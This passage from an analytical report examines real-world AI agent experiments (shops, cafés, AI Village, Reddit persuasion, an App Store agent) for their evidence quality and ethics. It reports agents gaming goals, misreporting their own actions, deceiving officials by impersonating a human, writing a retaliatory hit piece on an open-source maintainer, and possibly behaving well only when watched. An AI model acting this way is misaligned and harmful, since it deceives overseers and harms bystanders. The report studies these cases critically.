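| AI Village | Sage sets goals, helps stuck agents and approves some outreach; viewers wrote in the chat until mid-2025 | What the 2025 agents would have raised without viewers |
| Moltbook | The site suggested topics, and operators wrote personality files | Which posts people wrote or dictated |
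| Freysa | Developers wrote the rules and changed them between rounds | Whether they added money to the first prize |
| Truth Terminal | Andy Ayrey trained the model, chose among drafts and controlled the wallet | What share of drafts he held back |
| Tee Hee He | Developers wrote the code and prompt, then locked themselves out for seven days | Whether the outside service passed on the model's text unchanged |
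| Alpha Arena | Nof1 wrote and tuned the prompts, and nobody intervened in trades | The private instructions |

Some of these gaps are easier to excuse than others. Nobody could list every human influence on Moltbook, because each agent had its own operator, but Andon Labs runs one store in San Francisco and could record every approval there.

### Help can flatter an agent or hold it back

A small amount of human help, such as blocking one purchase, can turn an agent's loss into a profit. Suppose a shop agent proposes 20 purchases a week. Nineteen earn $5 each, and one loses $150 because the agent didn't look up the cost. Without a reviewer, the shop's weekly result is 19 × $5 − $150 = −$55. If a reviewer blocks the bad purchase, the shop earns $95. The agent is no better at pricing, but the accounts don't show its mistake.

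The reviewer can also do harm. If approvals are slow and customers cancel eight of the good orders, profit falls to 11 × $5 = $55. The Village's 2026 fundraisers were similarly delayed while they waited for a way to ask Sage's permission to contact strangers. At Andon Market, two people wanted to buy mugs, but the employee beside them had no permission to take their money. Anthropic's staged set-up may have contributed to the first shopkeeper's confusion about its own identity.

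The clearest evidence on human guidance comes from outside the shop experiments. Kapoor and colleagues describe a test in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a small neural network to work like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and turned in solutions that gamed the goal. When a person guided it, Claude Code succeeded, and the network handled calculations it had not seen in training. None of the shop or Village runs had both a guided and an unguided version, so any estimate of how much humans contributed to them is a guess.

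### Five interventions or one

Careful people disagree about which human interventions to count. The App Store agent needed five manual interventions, but Kapoor and colleagues report one avoidable intervention as their headline result. They leave out the other four because Apple's rules required human action or because the software failed. For instance, Apple blocks simulated clicks on some security dialogs, so no agent could have clicked through them.

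One of the excused interventions is harder to set aside. OpenClaw, the scaffold, crashed, and a person restarted it. The team classifies this as an infrastructure fault and says that this was a judgment call. That classification is right for measuring what the model can do. But a company that installs an agent depends on both the model and the scaffold. Without the restart the agent would have stopped, so by that standard it needed help twice.

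Short labels leave out even more. In the same paper, a survey of ten such projects lists the human role as "setup-only" in the AI Village and "monitoring" in Project Vend. But in the Village, Sage restarted agents that had given up, and viewers sent the 2025 agents advice, errands and money. In Project Vend's office shop, people checked purchases and restored Seymour Cash as manager after the shopkeeper had announced a human chief executive. Tekofsky, one of the paper's authors, works on the Village, so the "setup-only" label can't come from ignorance of how the project runs, and probably no single word describes the human role.

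Andon Labs' account of its store has the same problem. Petersson told USA Today that apart from the lease Luna "has full autonomy", but according to Moneywise, the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space. When a Hacker News user asked for logs that separated human decisions from the agent's, the reply was a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*. It listed orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human had approved first, and said that Luna asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. The post then shifted from who made each decision to whether Luna "owns the outcomes".

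The post could be accurate despite the approval rule if the orders were small. But an agent's description of its own independence is poor evidence, especially when that agent had told a reporter it signed a lease it hadn't signed. The logs would show whether it placed the orders on its own.

### When the model and the scaffold change together

Operators usually intervene during a long run. Suppose a shop loses $100 a week. The operator installs a newer model and a better scaffold in the same month, and the shop starts to earn $50 a week.

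| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | −$100 | Never run |
| **New model** | Never run | +$50 |

The gain is $150, but what caused it depends on the two combinations that nobody ran. Every row below fits the observed results.

| Old model, new scaffold | New model, old scaffold | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +$50 | −$100 | The scaffold produced the whole gain |
| −$100 | +$50 | The model produced the whole gain |
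| −$25 | −$25 | Each produced half |
| −$100 | −$100 | Neither helped without the other |
| +$120 | −$150 | The new model was worse, and the scaffold more than made up for it |

If the new model and the new scaffold helped only when used together, no fixed share of the improvement could be attributed to the model, even with results for all four combinations of old and new. The new model would be worth nothing in the old scaffold and $150 a week in the new one.

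Random variation makes the comparison even slower. Suppose weekly profit has a standard deviation of $200 for reasons unrelated to the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $150 difference in average weekly profit between two versions at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 200² ÷ 150² ≈ 28 weeks of each version, if the weeks are independent. Testing all four versions in turn in one shop would take more than two years.

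Anthropic made many changes to its shop during 2025, and it admits that there was no "completely clean demarcation between phases". Its profit chart marks when some of the changes happened, but timing alone can't separate the effect of a new tool from that of a new model or of customers losing interest in haggling.

Sage's two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 come closer to a proper comparison because they used the same model, but they had different memories as well as different scaffolds.

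### The customers change too

Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the set-ups from both phases, so the shop experiment has one two-by-two comparison that varies both the set-up and the customers.

| | Anthropic's offices | The newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| **First set-up, Claude Sonnet 3.7** | Lost money in spring 2025 | More than $1,000 in the red |
| **Second set-up, newer models and a manager** | Steady weekly profits by the end of the year | Gave everything away again |

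This is the closest any of the shop runs came to a replication. The first set-up failed with two different groups of people, so it is unlikely that Anthropic's staff were simply unusually difficult customers. The second set-up made money in one place while giving away stock in the other, so whatever had improved was not enough to withstand customers determined to break it.

The comparison is still lopsided. The journalists had a week of practice before the second version arrived, and they were looking for a story. Anthropic's own staff had been playing tricks for months and were bored with it. A fairer test would have split the newsroom in two and given each half a different version at the same time.

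Customers who attack a shop for fun show its operator the worst case, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary shop would lose stock this way. That limits how others can use the result, but it is not a flaw in the exercise, because Anthropic chose the newsroom to get an adversarial setting outside its control.

Novelty can help or hurt a project's results. In Anthropic's office it attracted people who wanted free tungsten, and profits rose as it wore off. In the San Francisco store it attracted curious visitors who may not return, and the Village's second fundraiser did worse because it was no longer new. A month of results from a new project is therefore a poor guide to its second year, and it isn't clear in advance whether those results will be too high or too low.

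### Who tells the story, and who can check it

Business Today (2026) reports that Andon Labs works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose models it also ranks. In its Y Combinator entry, the company declares that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", a view that its stores and cafés illustrate. These interests don't make its reports false, and it has an incentive to report failures as well as successes, since failures bring publicity too. Anthropic also published an account of its own model losing money and claiming to wear a blazer, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

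The larger problem is that outsiders can usually confirm that something happened but not why. After Luna's dismissal of an employee was reported, the news site Pirate Wires went to the store, where another worker confirmed it. The account of what Luna had read and who had prompted it came from Andon Labs. Nobody outside the company could read the exchange and judge whether Luna had made the decision itself or been led to it.

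Open-ended projects also let the operator choose when to draw conclusions. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) notes that it isn't clear how long the café experiment will last. If an operator can stop in a good month or wait for a better one, the final balance will tend to be higher than usual. Alpha Arena had a closing date, but a few days still changed which model was ahead.

Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a run because developers withdraw old models. The model that ran the shop in spring 2025 may not be available to anyone who wants to test it in 2027. Operators can avoid this by using a model that anyone can download, but such models are often weaker than the best commercial systems. The problem is worse for long runs, because the model is already old by the time the operator has written up the results.

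### What one run can establish

The best defence of these projects is that they are exploratory. Nobody designing a benchmark would have thought to include a contract for onions that breaks a 1958 law, or an agent that blames its own typing errors on an enemy. Anthropic says that Project Vend exposed it to the "sheer variety of unexpected situations" that an autonomous model can meet, and that simulations "only get you so far". Once a failure has been seen, a controlled test can measure it. For example, after an agent managing a store forgot its own handbook, researchers could test which rules are kept in a summary, and experiments of that kind now exist.

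Kapoor and colleagues also argue that a single run can give early warning of what agents may soon do. Benchmarks need many tasks because they measure average performance, but early warning depends on the best case, and one success is enough to show that something is possible. The App Store now contains an app that an agent built and submitted, so Apple has reason to prepare for many more. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

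A single success is weak evidence that an agent would succeed again. An agent that succeeds in only one of twenty attempts still has a 5% chance of publishing its app on the first try. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and suggest reporting success over many attempts, or per dollar spent, where that is affordable. Profitability is a question about averages, so one shop that made money once, with help, in a good month, doesn't show that such shops generally make money.

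Good conduct is even harder to establish than profit. Andon Labs had seven physical machines in August 2025. If, hypothetically, all seven had gone a month without anything like the blue-blazer episode, the chance of one per machine per month could still be as high as 35%, because at that rate all seven would have a clean month about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent it was being tested, reasoning that a success demonstrates the ability either way. They grant that this reasoning fails for tests of alignment, where a model might behave well only because someone is watching.

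A single run is strong evidence that a failure can happen, decent evidence that an ability exists, and weak evidence about how often to expect either.

### Proposals for better practice

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every project of this kind lacked at least one basic element, such as a clear statement of what it measured or a record of human help. They recommend that operators:

- state which ability they are measuring and what a success would imply;
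- record when, why and how people step in;
- analyse the agent's logs and publish them;
- have software watch the run as it happens and flag anomalies;
- do trial runs first;
- report the cost.

A log of each human intervention would be the most useful record for the shop experiments. An entry might read, "Tuesday, 10:40: agent asked to buy 40 metal cubes at $90, reviewer refused because the shop had listed them at $60." From such entries, a reader could recalculate the accounts as if nobody had stepped in. A count of interventions wouldn't be enough, because one refused order might affect the accounts more than restocking the fridge fifty times.

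Published logs are necessary for evaluating agents but not sufficient, because they can be too long for a person to read in full. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a bare pass or fail can hide shortcuts that inflate a score and faults in the test that lower it. *Transect* (2026), which describes a free tool for analysing logs, gives an example in which agents produced almost 13 million tokens. A person would need about 650 hours to read that much, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

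Researchers therefore have language models do the reading, but an analyst can then change the question, the categories or the judging model until a pattern appears. The choice of definition can also change the result. The Village's agents look honest if only deliberate lies count, but unreliable if every false claim in an email counts. Transect has the analyst write down the task and the categories of behaviour in a reusable file, and keeps the choice of judging model separate. A second team can then see these choices and repeat the analysis or change one part of it, though the choices may still be poor.

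The list of six practices leaves out two useful ones. The first is to run several copies of the same agent at once from the same starting point, which shows how much a result owes to luck. The second is to put a person in the agent's place. Anthropic wrote of its shop that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Nobody has tested that comparison by giving a person the same fridge, budget and chat channel for a month. Customers in such a test shouldn't know whether the shopkeeper is a person or an AI, because they might otherwise try tricks like forged documents only on the AI.

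### Which cases came closest

| Practice | Closest case | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Record of interventions | App Store test | Only one run, nearly all of it spent waiting for Apple |
| Published logs | App Store test, AI Village | In the Village, a systematic list of human help |
| Parallel runs | Alpha Arena | More than one account per model |
| Repeat with newer models | AI Village fundraiser | The same audience and rules |
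| Human comparison | Vending-Bench | More than one person, and a real shop |
| Random assignment | *Selling in the Wild* | An agent with more to do than chat |

The App Store test was the best documented. Its team published the full logs, the costs and each kind of intervention, and pointed out which of its own decisions readers might dispute. It was also by far the easiest to document, because it involved one agent doing one job with a clear end.

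Among the runs that lasted for months, the AI Village did best. Anyone can watch it, Sage has published corrections to the agents' claims and its own counts of their falsehoods, and one goal was repeated. Kapoor and colleagues put its running cost at about $50,000 a year, which helps in judging the $1,984 raised by the first fundraiser. It has one long history instead of many short ones because its main purpose is to show the public what current agents can do.

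The shop experiments produced better stories, but their public records were worse. Andon Labs deserves credit for disclosing, in its write-up of the dismissal, the human prompting that made its claim of a first less impressive. It could disclose human involvement across the whole store without exposing employees' messages by publishing a spreadsheet of purchases with the amount, date and approver of each. That would answer most of the question raised on Hacker News in April.

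## Effects on people who did not agree to take part

The staff who haggled with the office shopkeeper and the baristas who corrected Mona's orders knew they were dealing with an AI experiment. Other people got involved because an agent found their email address, sent code to their project or answered their post. The best-documented examples are an email to a famous programmer, an attack on a volunteer and comments on Reddit. AI laboratories and a government institute also ran agent tests in 2026 that reached external organisations and individuals.

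### A thank-you email on Christmas Day

On 25 December 2025, Sage's goal for the AI Village was "Do random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what it did from the Village's public logs. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was third on its list that morning. The agent got his address by adding ".patch" to the link for one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Within six minutes of reporting that it had found the address, it had sent him six paragraphs of praise.

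The email named the model, linked to the project and warned that the recipient was dealing with an AI whose conversations are public. Pike still wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember being so angry, and objected that an industry he considers ruinously wasteful had sent a machine to thank him for simple software.

The Village's summary, which It's FOSS quotes in *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, mentions complaints from two other prominent programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, and hundreds of unsolicited emails. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, received one signed by Claude Haiku 4.5 and replied in *Thanks AI!* with a sarcastic letter of thanks to the "purveyors" of AI.

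Binksmith, Sage's director, answered Willison within a day. Sage had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails and added this to their prompt. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should probably have acted when the agents began emailing charities during the poverty goal in October. Willison objects less to the agents' mistakes than to letting them write to strangers without human review. He also criticises Sage for signing the emails with the model's name, which led some people to blame Anthropic.

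Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* sympathises with Pike but notes that more than forty years ago he designed a program that posted in online discussion groups under a human-sounding name and fooled many readers. Unlike those posts, the Village's email made clear who had written it.

### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change described as making one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was meant for human contributors.

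The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, ego and insecurity, published it, and linked to it under the closed submission. This took about two hours, according to the agent's own report, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The report lists the lessons "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and includes a plan to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

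In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he closed the submission because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, to spare its volunteers work. He had also reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have spent doing it himself. An agent that never returns to the project gets nothing from such an exercise. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

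Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that an AI had made up, and had to withdraw the article.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He had wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. When the agent told him about the criticism, he replied that it should act more professionally. He apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

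### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They posted 1,783 comments (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*) from 13 accounts (heise online, *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*). The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, so the system was closer to a workflow than to an autonomous agent. The experiment is the only one of these projects that an ethics committee saw beforehand.

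The AI accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second model read users' past posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes that model's prompt, which included the false claim that users "have provided informed consent". The researchers reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did.

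The community's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important in a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then made a fuller apology and decided not to publish.

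### What an ethics committee would ask

Studies without consent can be ethical. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge gained must justify the lack of consent. Researchers must tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, whoever is responsible for that community must agree to it first.

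| Condition | Thank-you emails | Attack on Shambaugh | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday risk only | Yes | No, a named person faced a public attack | Probably not, once an account posed as a trauma counsellor |
| No other method | No, people could have signed up to receive messages | No, the agent could have worked on projects that welcomed it | Disputed |
| Knowledge worth the missing consent | Doubtful | Doubtful, since the operator kept no usable record | Plausible, but the results went unpublished |
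| Prompt explanation and a way out | Partly, the email explained itself | No | Moderators learned of it afterwards |
| Community's agreement | Not applicable | No, it broke matplotlib's rule | No |

The Reddit study's claim that no other method would do is the hardest to judge. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using posts downloaded from the same community, without writing to anyone there. That method avoids deceiving people, but it can't show how someone reacts to a reply in a live argument. The researchers could still have asked the moderators, who say they often help with studies when asked in advance. The possibility that the moderators would refuse did not justify failing to ask them.

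The Zurich committee had raised much of this in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules.

Most agent experiments never reach an ethics committee. Researchers usually submit projects for review because a university, funder or journal requires it. In the United States, the main federal rule on research with human subjects covers work that federal agencies conduct or fund. It normally doesn't cover a start-up that pays for its own shop or a hobbyist with a rented server. Calling the project an experiment makes little difference, and nobody reviewed the plans of Rathbun's operator.

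Review would also need to work differently for agents. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist. The actions of an agent with a broad goal are even harder to foresee, because reviewers have no fixed procedure to read in advance. A committee would probably have approved the goal "random acts of kindness". It would have helped more to ask whom the agents could contact, who would read their messages before they were sent, and what would make Sage stop the run.

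### Who answers for the harm

A comment from Rathbun's account disputed that its operator was responsible, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. But the operator could turn the agent off, and eventually did. He had also written its personality file, which included the instruction "Don't stand down" and called the agent a programming god, and had scheduled it to look for projects and submit code. Dog owners are often held responsible for bites they didn't intend, and the operator had considerably more control over the agent than they have over their dogs.

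How much the operator directed the agent is less certain. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, and he considers this good evidence of autonomy. Like the timing of posts on Moltbook, this activity can't rule out that the operator had told the agent beforehand to retaliate, which Shambaugh acknowledges. He later believed the operator's denial and put the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5%, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*. The operator has since deleted the agent's machine, so its internal logs can't be used to settle the question.

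Ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent, but the operator is responsible in both cases. The companies that made the models may share some blame, since the personality file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

In the Reddit case, the university says that responsibility lies with the researchers because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study afterwards. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling of users, first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals. The researchers remain anonymous, so anyone upset by a false story of rape had no named person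 to complain to.

Operators seem to have acted faster when they were easy to find. Pike's email linked to Sage's project, and Sage changed the prompt by the next day. Nobody could identify Rathbun's operator, and the agent went on submitting code for most of a week.

### The case for going ahead anyway

The effects on any one person are usually small, as defenders of such experiments can point out, but they can add up. If 300 people each spent two minutes on an unwanted email, the total would be ten hours, and the agent was sending one about every fifteen minutes. The effect was larger for Shambaugh, who lost hours and whose name is now attached to the attack in search results and news stories. Groups can be harmed too. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they were arguing with humans, a trust the community depends on.

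Companies also often test things on customers without asking. The online stores in *Selling in the Wild* tried out a sales agent this way, and few people would call that an outrage. But those visitors had chosen to visit a shop and could leave, whereas Pike and Shambaugh were not customers at all. Even so, a test isn't always acceptable just because its subjects are customers. Facebook drew wide criticism in 2014 for altering people's newsfeeds to study their moods, and later admitted that it had handled the study badly.

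The Reddit researchers had a better version of this argument, because members of r/changemyview ask strangers to try to persuade them. But members who invited argument still had every reason to expect that a commenter who described being raped was human.

The most serious defence of these experiments is that a small harm now may prevent a large one later. Shambaugh's case partly supports this, because it gave the public an early example of cheap, personalised attacks by software, and people can now read the file that shaped the agent. But nearly everything useful came from the work of Shambaugh and a volunteer who showed him how to analyse the activity data. The Zurich researchers withheld their findings, so the people they deceived got little in return. Sage had already seen its agents send false claims to charities, but didn't stop the emails until famous programmers complained.

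### What changed, and which rules now apply

Sage's new rule was only an instruction, and Willison at first thought cutting off the agents' email accounts would have been better. He then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. Sage later added the approval step that delayed the 2026 fundraisers. After the complaints, the agents began building a prototype where people could sign up to receive acts of kindness.

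The University of Zurich's ethics committee promised a stricter review and said it would consult online communities before experiments on them. The university's *Leitfaden zur Nutzung von KI-Systemen*, a general guideline dated 28 April 2026, requires people to declare AI content they publish without substantial revision. The guideline would do little about a researcher who has already left the university. Reddit says it improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

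Platform rules already covered much of this conduct. Reddit bans misleading impersonation, and GitHub's terms make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for its actions. Platforms can close an account under these rules, but the injured person still doesn't learn who was behind it. Shambaugh therefore wants laws that make agents identifiable, tie them to their operators and hold those operators liable.

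The European Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Such a rule is relevant to the Reddit comments and to Luna, which told some job applicants that it was an AI only when they asked. It would have made no difference to Pike or Shambaugh, because both knew they were dealing with an AI.

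## What the experiments imply for autonomous businesses and for alignment research

The agents' financial results so far support two opposite forecasts. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect agents to manage real companies before long, while sceptics can answer that nearly every agent that had to find its own customers has lost money. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, want to know how agents behave when money is at stake, whether or not the business succeeds.

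### Soon, or not yet

After the first phase of its office shop, Anthropic called AI middle managers plausible in the near future. In December 2025, it described agents as "on the cusp" of running a business by themselves but added that "we're not there yet". Petersson went further in June 2026, telling Lichtenberg that AI could fully take over a vending business now, a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He thinks the danger to existing companies will come from rivals with almost no staff, and he advises large firms to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business to see where the AI fails.

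Petersson's vending forecast has the best support, because the machines in Anthropic's offices ended 2025 with steady profits. The Walmart forecast has very little support. Andon Labs has tried one store and one café with employees, and both have lost money. Petersson also says that agents do better in simpler operations.

The sceptical evidence has grown since the store opened. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate report with "No Customers" in its headline. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the café lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. Andon Labs now lists fifteen companies in its Million-Bench, with five run by models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All fifteen lost money, a total of $2,742, and together they made 12 sales. The five run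 by OpenAI models lost the least, an average of $89 each, but sold nothing. In a trial that reportedly lasted 77 hours, an agent could rank well just by spending little.

Operators with no stake in the technology have had similar trouble. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes Evan Ratliff's company, HurumoAI. An agent dismissed the one human intern by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. Ratliff estimates that a tenth of what the agents tell him is made up. The company had an app with some users but no income.

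Most new businesses lose money at first, and few human founders would look successful after a 77-hour trial. A better test is whether a shop run by an agent could cover its costs.

### What a small shop has to earn

Luna estimated that Andon Market cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer. Rent and wages alone would come to about $14,300, so the cost estimate probably leaves out stock and model usage.

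Model usage fees vary widely. GPT-6 Astra's fees for a simulated year of vending come to about $68 a month. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs ran for 72 hours used about $400 each, or $4,000 per 30-day month at that rate, even though almost all of them set themselves to sleep for most of the run. The table shows the gross margin (the share of the selling price left after paying for the goods) that the store would need to break even.

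| Monthly sales | Margin needed with model usage at $68 | Margin needed with model usage at $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 205% | 261% |
| $15,000 | 96% | 122% |
| $30,000 | 48% | 61% |
| $40,000 | 36% | 46% |

With sales of $7,000 a month, the store would lose money even if its suppliers gave it the stock for free. If goods cost half their selling price, it would need sales of about $28,700 a month to break even with the cheap model, four times what it had.

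An agent can still save money by replacing a manager. If a human manager would cost $5,000 a month, the cheap agent saves about $4,930 of that, which lowers the break-even point by nearly $9,900 in monthly sales. The saving disappears if the agent loses that much in sales through mistakes like those that left two visitors trying for two weeks to buy a pair of mugs. It also disappears if Andon Labs' staff spend about 23 hours a week stepping in to help, at an assumed $50 an hour.

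The store's losses are weak evidence against AI managers in particular, because a human manager with the same rent and as few customers would have lost more each month unless they sold far more candles.

### METR's time horizon

On its Vending-Bench 2 page, Andon Labs predicts that models will soon manage entire businesses, partly because agents can now write code on their own for hours. The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

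METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model to run the office shop. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, 16 hours would become 128 in a year, or more than three working weeks.

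A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent can work unattended. The agent may finish in much less time or run for much longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its one-hour horizon, ran the office shop for a month, though badly.

Time horizon is a poor measure of how well an agent can run a shop, because a shop can survive errors such as a badly priced candle. If the risk of failure were constant over time, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would get through an eight-hour day without failing 71% of the time, and through thirty such days about once in 33,000 attempts. That estimate is far too pessimistic for a shop, whose success depends on how much each error costs and whether anyone notices it.

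In another way, the horizon overstates what agents can do. METR's tasks come with a clear goal and a way to check the result, while a shopkeeper has to notice what needs doing. Counting an employee's late arrivals would take a person a few minutes, well within the horizon of any recent model, but Luna failed because it never started counting. METR's tasks also don't involve people who haggle or forge board minutes. A longer horizon should help an agent with jobs such as comparing suppliers or building a website, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent will still follow its own rules in the fifth month.

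### Project Deal

So far the agents have mostly sold to people, but customers may soon send their own agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this with 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers became the prompt for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and bargained on Slack for a week without consulting anyone.

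Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of having an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't know which until they completed a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

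| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The median item cost $12, so a few dollars matter. The average participant sold and bought 2.7 items in the real market. At that rate, a person with Haiku would have been about $14 worse off than a person with Opus, before counting the deals that Haiku failed to make. The price estimates come only from completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it also found better opportunities. Telling an agent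 to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

Anthropic's more worrying finding is that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Haiku's deals were rated 4.06 for fairness and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to settle the question, because if 61% of people really did prefer the Opus results, it would show a significant preference only about one time in six. Also, neither mixed market was real, so no Haiku deal in them was carried out.

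Random assignment makes this the cleanest comparison of models in any of the trading or shop experiments. But the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money from their employer, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. Even so, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another claimed to have been busy moving house. In a real market, a retailer could afford a better model than most of its customers, and the gap might cost those customers more than a few dollars.

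### Pion: a business for anyone's agent

On 14 September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it was opening Pion, the platform its own agents run on, to other people. According to iXBT.com's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), the user sets a general direction, and a supervising agent called Andonos keeps the other agents to it and reports back. The agents have a secure terminal, email, a phone line, a browser and banking. The user can step in at any level but doesn't have to. Andon Labs had used Pion internally for more than a year to run its vending machines, the store, the café and some radio stations, and the company admits that the businesses on the platform still lose money. Access is through a waiting list, and some teams that test Pion receive grants.

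Pion could provide many businesses under many owners on the same scaffold, which the field has lacked. The results would be easy to misread, because owners will choose businesses they think suit an agent and people will hear about the ones that do well. The figures would be informative only if Andon Labs published the accounts of every business that joined, including those that closed in the first month.

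Andon Labs presents Pion as part of its safety work. Its announcement, which the French site Developpez translates in *Andon Labs lance Pion*, says the platform grew out of the question of when AI systems will be able to acquire resources on their own. Andon Labs thinks autonomous companies would be good if a human controlled them and the model was aligned, because goods would become much cheaper. But a misaligned system could use a company to earn money for its own goals. Higher profits earned without human help would therefore encourage investors but worry safety researchers.

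### What alignment researchers gain

Shops run by agents produce failures that test designers had not thought of, such as the onion contract. They also show whether an agent will lie to a real person when the lie would work. Observer reports that Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it assumed that officials would give a human priority. Agents in Vending-Bench also lie to suppliers, but they may know that the suppliers are software. Mona was writing to a public authority, and nobody had told it to maximise a score. This is one incident, reported by the company, but it is evidence against the view that models deceive only in games.

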